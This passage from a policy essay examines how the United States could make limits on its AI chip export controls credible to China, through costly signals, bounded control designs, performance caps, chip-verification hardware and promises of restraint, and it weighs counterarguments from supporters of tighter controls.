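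Abiri objects on different grounds, arguing that a lead gained by cutting safety rules would disappear within months because AI capabilities spread so quickly, while the loss of oversight could do lasting damage. If he is right, chip controls would also struggle to preserve a lead, which weakens the case for them. Abiri adds that good regulation can help innovation, but he acknowledges that much of the research on this concerns environmental rules. An emissions standard may lead a carmaker to develop a better engine, but it is less clear that having to delay a release would lead an AI laboratory to develop a better model.

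American rivalry with China also doesn't depend on what Chinese leaders believe. Even if they were completely reassured about the chip controls, an American company could still warn Congress that China was about to pull ahead. Reassurance would help on the American side only if it changed what China did and American politicians noticed.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Matthew Rendall and two co-authors argued in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, fear of containment has not so far produced the race described in the models. Their evidence is fairly thin. They note that the two countries lack the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and that China's public statements and actions don't obviously suggest it wants to reach superintelligence first. They also quote the researcher Seán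 Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

American companies may well exaggerate the Chinese threat to avoid regulation, but that is only weak evidence that there is no threat. A government's public silence about racing is also weak evidence that it isn't racing, because it might prefer not to say so.

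A chip shortage could also make a country that was racing look like one that was not. A government that badly wanted superintelligence but had a small share of the world's computing power might build chip factories, look for efficient methods and use existing models in industry while it waited, much as China has done. If the shortage ended and China still concentrated on industrial uses, that would be much better evidence that it did not want to race.

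China's actions are better evidence of its aims than its silence. The government's 2025 "AI Plus" policy is mainly about spreading AI through the economy, and calls for a thriving open-source ecosystem. A state seeking a decisive advantage would be reluctant to let its companies give their best models to everyone, including the American armed forces. Open release is not conclusive evidence, because a country that is behind has less to lose by sharing, and gains if free models reduce the leader's profits. But it is hard to reconcile with a secret national project that includes China's leading companies.

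Some of those companies do have larger ambitions. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, set out a path to superintelligence in September 2025, and DeepSeek says its goal is human-level AI. Companies could race each other without orders from Beijing, and the danger of an accident would be much the same. Rendall and colleagues' claim is more convincing about the Chinese state than about every Chinese laboratory.

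They also warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of an AI race takes hold. This claim matters most for anyone who wants to make American limits more believable, but it is untested because it predicts how Chinese leaders would respond to a belief they may not yet fully hold. If China did change course and begin to race, there would probably be visible signs. Chinese companies might stop publishing their best models, or the government might move scarce chips from many companies into one project and restrict what its researchers could publish. In 2026, the Chinese start-up Moonshot was still developing its Kimi K3 as an open model.

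## How could a government make limits believable?

A government can make a limit on its restrictions more believable by ensuring that it would suffer for breaking the limit, or by giving up the power to break it. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces the idea to the 1950s, when Thomas Schelling argued that states could make their commitments more credible by tying their own hands. Schelling was thinking mainly of threats to go to war, but a promise to stop restricting at a certain point raises a similar doubt about whether the state will want to keep its word when the time comes.

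### Four kinds of cost

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders tie their hands when they create a penalty, such as voters' anger, that they will face only if they break the commitment. They sink costs when they spend something up front that they can't recover, whatever they do later. In Fearon's model, leaders did better on average by tying their hands, even though this made war more likely than sinking costs did.

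*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) added two more kinds of signaling cost, installment costs and reducible costs. A state pays installment costs in the future whatever it does. It pays reducible costs immediately but can offset them later by keeping its word. Real signals often mix kinds. When the United States builds a nuclear base on an ally's territory, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost.

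The table gives an invented example of each kind, in which country A wants country B to believe that A will not tighten its chip rule.

| Kind of cost | What A does | When A pays | What A loses by breaking the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Spends $1 billion on an office to license civilian buyers | Now | Nothing extra |
| Installment | Signs a ten-year contract, which it cannot cancel, to fund joint inspections | Every year | Nothing extra |
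| Tied hands | Passes a law that makes it pay its chipmakers $6 billion if it tightens the rule | Only if it tightens | $6 billion |
| Reducible | Deposits $10 billion with a neutral bank, which returns $1 billion a year while the limit holds | Now | Whatever is left in the bank |

Even if A sought dominance, it might well pay for the office. Suppose B would slow its own chip programme if it trusted A. If A's aims were limited, it might value that trust at $2 billion because relations would be calmer. If A sought dominance, it might value the trust at $5 billion because B would be more dependent when A tightened the rule. A dominance-seeking A would then match any sum that a limited A was willing to spend, so B would learn nothing about A's aims from the office or the inspection contract. The concessions in Kydd's model are more informative because they hurt a hostile state more than a benign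 one.

The compensation law changes what A would gain by cheating. A dominance-seeker that passed the law to win B's trust would lose $6 billion and gain only $5 billion if it later tightened the rule. It might refuse to pass the law, and B could then infer something about its aims. Or it might pass the law and keep to the limit, in which case B would get what it wanted without learning A's aims. The deposit has the same effect at first, but after five years only $5 billion would be left in the bank, so a patient dominance-seeker could wait and then cheat.

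Quek also tested the four kinds of cost in experiments. Sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made a signal more credible than a costless one only when they were large. Reducible costs helped even when they were small, which suggests that a modest deposit might be a good way to begin. However, Quek developed the theory mainly around threats, and officials judging a real deposit would want to know who controlled the bank holding it.

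### Six designs for a bounded control

A government can also write limits into the control itself. The table compares six ways to do this.

| Design | Limit it expresses | How B could check it | How A could undo it | Security cost to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria for adding and removing items | Scope and removal | Compare each change with the criteria | Write vague criteria or invoke an exception | B learns what A fears |
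| Expiry date | Duration | See whether the rule lapses | Renew it as a matter of routine | A useful rule may lapse in a political deadlock |
| Guaranteed licences for civilian uses | Purpose | Count approvals and deliveries | Delay applications or redefine "civilian" | Some chips will reach military users |
| Allied consent to expansion | Scope | Ask the allies | Act alone or put pressure on the allies | One ally can block an urgent rule |
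| Consultation before new rules | Scope, by ruling out surprises | See whether the notice came first | Declare an emergency | B gains time to stockpile |
| Hardware that verifies use | Purpose | Inspect the chips and their records | Stop accepting the records as proof | B may learn to fool the hardware |

Published criteria would be most informative if they named the danger. A could promise to restrict a chip only after publishing a finding that the chip made a specified military task much easier, and to lift the restriction once that finding no longer held. Triolo recommends regular reviews of the thresholds and a standing panel of industry experts. The panel would know the technology, but many of its members would profit from looser rules, so its advice would be weak evidence of what security required. CSIS proposes that Washington and Beijing discuss common standards for adding items,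 listing and delisting companies, checking buyers, and applying controls abroad.

An expiry date makes a government decide again whether to keep a rule, and its rival can learn from the decision. Suppose rival B thinks government A is equally likely to want narrow denial or dominance. B expects A to renew an outdated rule 30% of the time if it wants narrow denial and 90% of the time if it wants dominance. If A renews the rule, B's belief that A wants dominance should rise to 75%. If A lets the rule lapse, it should fall to about 13%. But B learns nothing from a renewal if A renews every rule automatically, even when its aims are limited.

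A guarantee of civilian licences needs a deadline. In a March 2026 CSIS survey of chip and information technology companies, 56% said their licence reviews took more than 180 days on average, and a third reported waits of over 300 days. If a better chip appears every two years, a buyer who waits 180 days loses about a quarter of the time in which the chip is the newest available. A could promise to approve applications automatically after 60 days unless officials refused them and gave reasons. B could then tell a refusal from a backlog, which Japan could not do in 1941.

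The guarantee could also depend on how the buyer's country regulates AI. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would let a country import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for the most powerful AI systems. Governments would register each chip, then track its owners and carry out random audits, and later add security features to the chips. Unlike the present thresholds, this would give China a condition it could meet. But China would find the condition credible only if it trusted the agency to certify a country that Washington disliked. Belfield also expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

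Allied consent helped keep CoCom's lists short, and it could limit chip controls in the same way. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, identifies commitments and costly signals as two major ways international institutions might influence states. A formal allied veto would be a commitment, because Washington would need other governments' agreement to expand the controls. Such agreement can be slow. According to CSIS, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996 to coordinate export controls, take an average of three years to agree on new or revised controls, and Russia, a member, can block any proposal.

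A smaller group of allies could act faster, but the United States would also have to stop acting alone, because an ally's consent doesn't limit it much if it can impose the rule anyway. CSIS notes that the United States claimed authority over Dutch chipmaking machines until the Dutch government adopted similar controls.

If A consults B before imposing a restriction, B has time to stockpile, but A can estimate the amount. If B normally buys 100,000 chips a month and can triple its purchases, three months' notice lets it buy 600,000 extra chips, or six months' normal supply. A could cap B's purchases at their usual level during the talks, which would remove most of the advantage of stockpiling without taking B by surprise.

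### A fixed cap and a moving cap

A rival can also infer something about the restricting state's aims from its choice of threshold. Suppose the best chips on the market double in performance every two years, and A caps the performance of chips sold to B at half that of today's best chip. A could leave the cap there, or keep raising it to half the performance of the best chip at the time.

| Years from now | Best chip | Fixed cap | Lag under the fixed cap | Moving cap | Lag under the moving cap |
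|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 2 years | 50 | 2 years |
| 2 | 200 | 50 | 4 years | 100 | 2 years |
| 4 | 400 | 50 | 6 years | 200 | 2 years |
| 8 | 1,600 | 50 | 10 years | 800 | 2 years |

After four years, the fixed cap has fallen from half the frontier to one eighth, and B's lag has grown from two years to six. Under a fixed cap, B knows what it can buy but not how far behind it will end up. A might choose such a cap because it fears one particular use, such as missile design, that does not need the newest chips, or because it wants the gap to grow. B could more easily tell these motives apart if A named the military task the cap is meant to prevent and let outside experts test whether slower chips could perform it.

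The moving cap guarantees that B never has to wait more than two years for a chip, which rules out the most extreme form of containment. But it also keeps B permanently in second place. If B thinks two years could decide who builds superintelligence first, it may fear a moving cap more than a fixed cap tied to a missile programme. A would also find it hard to justify a moving cap by pointing to any one weapon, because in two years it will sell the same chip that it calls too dangerous today. A moving cap suits a government that wants a modest, permanent lead, which was roughly American policy before September 2022.

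With real chips, "half the frontier" would mean a different lag for each kind of performance. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit computing performance of Nvidia's leading chips doubles every 1.43 years, while the speed at which they can move data to and from memory doubles only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. A chip with half the best available performance would therefore be about a year and a half behind in computing but more than three years behind in memory speed.

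A could avoid this problem by stating the lag directly and allowing B to buy any chip that had been on sale in A for two years. B could use a sales catalogue to check which chips qualified. A's companies could still weaken the promise by keeping their best chips for their own data centres instead of selling them. Triolo suggests redefining "cutting-edge" chips as Nvidia's Rubin generation, planned for 2026, or its Feynman generation, planned for 2028. That would relax the controls considerably, but B would have to trust officials to update the definition again later.

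A third option is a lag that shrinks. A could start with two years, reduce the lag to one year after four years of successful inspections, and end it after eight. The cap on chip performance would rise from 50% of the frontier to 71% and then 100%. B would have a way to catch up, and A would give up its lead only if the inspections worked. A would also have to guarantee B enough chips, because B can make up for slower chips by buying more of them. B needs twice as many at half the frontier's performance and eight times as many at one eighth.

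### Hardware that could show how buyers use chips

Several of these designs would be safer for A if it could check what B did with the chips. Ansari assessed 20 hardware-level mechanisms for governing AI and found that those a treaty would need most are the least developed.

Some monitoring is possible now. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long, for billing. Software can also recognise AI training from a data centre's use of power, memory and networks, and Ansari cites a system that did so with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But suppose 20 of 1,000 computing jobs are secret AI training, and the software classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would catch 19 of the 20 but also wrongly flag 49 of the other 980. It also couldn't distinguish a weapons model from a shopping assistant, since both would count as AI training. Nobody has systematically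 tested such systems against users trying to fool them.

Engineers could instead build a meter into each chip to count its calculations. One design would scatter 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, taking up less than 1% of its area. Another would put a separate processor in a sealed case to monitor everything that enters or leaves the chip. A cheaper option would adapt the performance counters already in Nvidia's H100, but Ansari thinks these are the easiest to tamper with, because Nvidia designed them to find faults. Ansari cites an estimate that a full system would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. If work had begun in 2026, the system would be in wide use between about 2031 and 2034.

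Ansari argues that the hardware needs to show clearly when someone has tampered with it, as the seals used by international nuclear inspectors do, but does not need to be impossible to break. That seems a sensible standard between two governments, because each mainly needs to know about cheating in time to respond. A meter alone would measure how much computing B did but not what it was for, so it would suit a cap on very large training runs better than a promise about civilian use.

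Verification hardware could also make B more afraid. Some designs would stop a chip from working unless it had a current licence, so whoever issued the licences could switch off B's data centres. B would have good reason to reject such chips, or to buy them only until it could make its own. B could more easily accept a published design that its engineers could inspect, with a meter but no remote off-switch.

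### Promising restraint with a lead

The limits so far concern what A will sell, but B might also want to know what A would do with a large lead in AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies this question for the United States. Patell and Guest are unsure whether powerful AI could give the country a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it get its way by every means of power and keep that position indefinitely. But a rival that expected such an advantage might attack to prevent it, so they ask how the United States could show that it would not threaten other countries' survival even if it could.

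A promise to sell chips is separate from a promise of restraint in using AI. The United States could sell China every civilian chip it wanted, and China could still fear an American superintelligence. The United States could also credibly promise not to use AI against China's government while denying China advanced chips for decades. In the race models, enmity depends on how bad a rival's victory would be, so a believable promise of restraint would reduce enmity more directly than a more generous chip rule would. However, China can check this year whether chips arrive, but it could not test American restraint until the United States already had the advantage.

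Patell and Guest describe two difficulties with such a promise. The power-shift problem is that powerful AI may make the state far richer and stronger. A penalty that looks large today may then look trivial, and other governments might be unable to impose it. The type-shift problem is that the state's aims may change after it makes the promise, because new leaders take office or the current ones come to enjoy their power.

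They adapt Fearon's signaling game to show how much harder this makes reassurance. The United States first sends a signal, and its rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the United States gains its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Suppose the United States would lose 20 in a war, and dominance would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would accept a sunk cost of up to 20 to prevent the war. An aggressive one would accept up to 120, because it would avoid the war and gain dominance. Since an aggressive government would accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would, the rival can't use sunk costs to tell which kind it faces. Installment costs fail for a similar reason.

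A penalty that applies only if the United States exploits its advantage can still work. If the penalty is at least 100, even an aggressive government will hold back. The rival will not learn whether the government is aggressive, but it will be safe either way. Patell and Guest doubt that voters' anger would be a large enough penalty.

They also calculate how much risk of a change in aims a rival would accept. Suppose the rival would lose 20 in a war now and 100 if the United States later exploited its advantage. The rival should hold back from war only if it thinks the chance of the United States turning aggressive is at most 20% (20/100). This assumes that nothing would restrain the new US government. A penalty of 100 would also restrain that government if it could still be enforced, so changing aims are most dangerous when the penalty is too small or the new leaders can escape it.

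The rival's own uncertainty makes the task easier. If it sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an 80% chance that the United States would get there first, and a 70% chance that it would exploit the advantage, the overall danger is 28%. Lowering just the last figure to 45% would cut the total to 18%, below the threshold for attacking. This is the most persuasive part of the case for restraint, because a set of imperfect signals could prevent a war even if none of them fully convinced the rival.

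Patell and Guest suggest that the government could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how American AI systems should behave. It could also appoint military leaders with records of restraint, tell more members of Congress about secret weapons programmes, and give Congress more say before a first strike. The details would matter, since a 2014 bill to give Congress a larger role covered combat "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted more than a week, and so might not have covered a quick attack by AI systems. Publicising new rules for AI weapons could also frighten a rival more, by convincing it that such weapons were close.

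### Giving up the option

A state can go further and remove its own ability to break the promise. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. For instance, the United States might build AI systems that could not design certain weapons, or that would refuse no matter who asked.

Developers cannot yet make AI systems reliably refuse to design weapons, and a user with a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals. The rival would also have to confirm that no secret systems lacked the safeguard. Even a system that refused to design weapons might make scientific discoveries that helped people design them, or help build a successor that would design them. A safeguard that persisted through every later generation would itself be dangerous, because it might prevent developers from correcting a mistake.

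The United States could instead put something valuable in escrow with a third party, which would destroy or keep it if Washington broke its promise. Patell and Guest suggest placing AI chips in a country where the United States has little control. American companies could use the chips remotely, so Washington could leave them there indefinitely and avoid the problem of a deposit that shrinks each year. The United States might still be strong enough to take the chips back by force, but it would have to do so at the same moment it attacked its rival, before the host could destroy them.

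Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such mechanisms today, and they are not sure that it should. Some would object that Washington should not make concessions to its adversaries. Patell and Guest reply that restraint would serve American interests by making an extremely damaging war less likely, and that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a nuclear war. This is a good answer in principle, but it does not show that any particular measure would reassure China enough to justify what the United States would give up.

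### What domestic policy can reveal

Giving Congress more power over war would be a domestic policy change, and a rival can learn from such changes even when they have nothing to do with foreign trade. Researchers have extended the two-round reassurance game to cover them. A state that frees political prisoners gets much the same result whatever its rival does, while one that cuts its weapons is in danger if its rival doesn't do the same. The state can therefore act on its real preferences about prisoners without much fear of exploitation.

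Suppose a benign state gains 1 from a cooperative act if its rival reciprocates and loses 0.9 if the rival exploits it. Let β be the share of the payoff that does not depend on the rival. If the state expects to be exploited, cooperating is worth β − 0.9(1 − β). Refusing is worth −0.1β, because the state would be acting against its own preferences. Cooperating is therefore better when β is above 0.45, however little the state trusts its rival. Above that level, the state can also make the cooperative act as large as it likes, whereas with a lower β, deep mistrust would limit it to a narrow range of sizes.

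The end of the Cold War offers some evidence that domestic policies can reassure a rival. The Soviet Union released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in 1986, and it increased the number of exit visas for Soviet Jews from about 1,000 that year to 80,000 in 1988. American officials were already taking such changes as evidence of new Soviet aims before the two countries signed a major nuclear treaty in December 1987. Illiberal policies could also be reassuring. In 1958, Egypt's crackdown on its Communists made American officials more willing to work with its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. In both cases, the policies were reassuring because they appealed only to a government whose interests were compatible with those of the United States.

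For AI, the closest equivalent might be a law requiring American companies to pass independent safety tests before they train or release their most powerful systems. Americans would benefit from fewer accidents whatever China did, and a government that put dominance above everything else would hesitate to slow its own laboratories. But the effects of such a law would depend more on the rival than the effects of freeing a prisoner do, because a Chinese company might use the delay to catch up. Chinese officials might also think that Washington had passed the law to please voters. The law would be better evidence that the United States was not racing recklessly than that its chip controls had limits.

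### The case against limits

American supporters of tighter controls think Washington already restrains itself too much. Feith (2026), a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank, made this case to a Senate committee in June 2026 in *AI and the American Dream*. He was not addressing signaling, but several of his points apply to any promise of limits.

One risk is that Chinese companies will exploit the gaps. Feith cites an estimate that through 2025, smugglers brought China computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. The middle estimate, about 660,000, would be a third of all China's AI computing power. A government that published exactly what it would not restrict would show smugglers and chip designers how to avoid the rules.

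Any measurable threshold has this weakness, as Nvidia's redesigned chips showed in 2022. A could reduce it by publishing the threshold's purpose and promising to close gaps only where they defeated that purpose. Narrower rules might also be easier to enforce. CSIS argues that self-restraint would let the United States concentrate its resources, and Triolo would have it stop chasing smugglers of older chips such as the A100. Neither proposal would do much about smuggling of the newest chips, which matter most to Feith.

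Promises also limit how a government can respond to surprises. Feith points to the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model as a warning of what AI may soon do, and expects similar shocks in biology. If Washington had promised in 2022 never to tighten its chip threshold, it would have had to break that promise a year later to control Nvidia's redesigned chips. An escape clause could help if A stated in advance what would trigger it. For example, A could reserve the right to tighten the rule if independent testers found that models trained on the permitted chips could carry out a specified kind of cyberattack. The clause would weaken the promise, but B could check whether the trigger had really occurred.

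The third danger is that the rival takes the concession and gives nothing back. Feith says Washington shelved its rule on affiliates of companies on the Entity List after Beijing threatened retaliation, which reopened an easy way around the list. A critic could add that although Washington had approved the sale of H200 chips to China, none had arrived by April 2026, possibly because Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy from Huawei. Feith also argues that relaxing the controls would not stop China's drive for self-reliance, which predates them, and would "subsidize it".

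If that is right, limits would do little to slow Chinese chipmaking. They might still affect how much China feared an American lead, which matters more for risky racing. A can also set a limit without conceding much. Feith cites figures that put Nvidia's leading chips at five to eight times the power of Huawei's best. A moving cap at half the frontier would therefore let China buy chips two and a half to four times as powerful as any it could make. If that seemed too dangerous, A could set the moving cap at one sixth of the frontier, roughly Huawei's level. With performance doubling every two years, the cap would trail the frontier by about five years. That rule would be very strict, but China could still predict what it would be able to buy.

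Losing flexibility can also make a promise informative. Suppose A promises never to restrict medical equipment, aircraft parts or the machines that make older chips, and passes a law requiring it to compensate the affected companies if it breaks the promise. A government worried only about advanced weapons gives up very little, because it had no plan to restrict these things, while one that wanted to hold B back generally or gain leverage in negotiations would lose some of its best tools. Such a promise would also be safer than selling frontier chips, though if A feared for its security, it might still want the option of restricting aircraft parts in a crisis.
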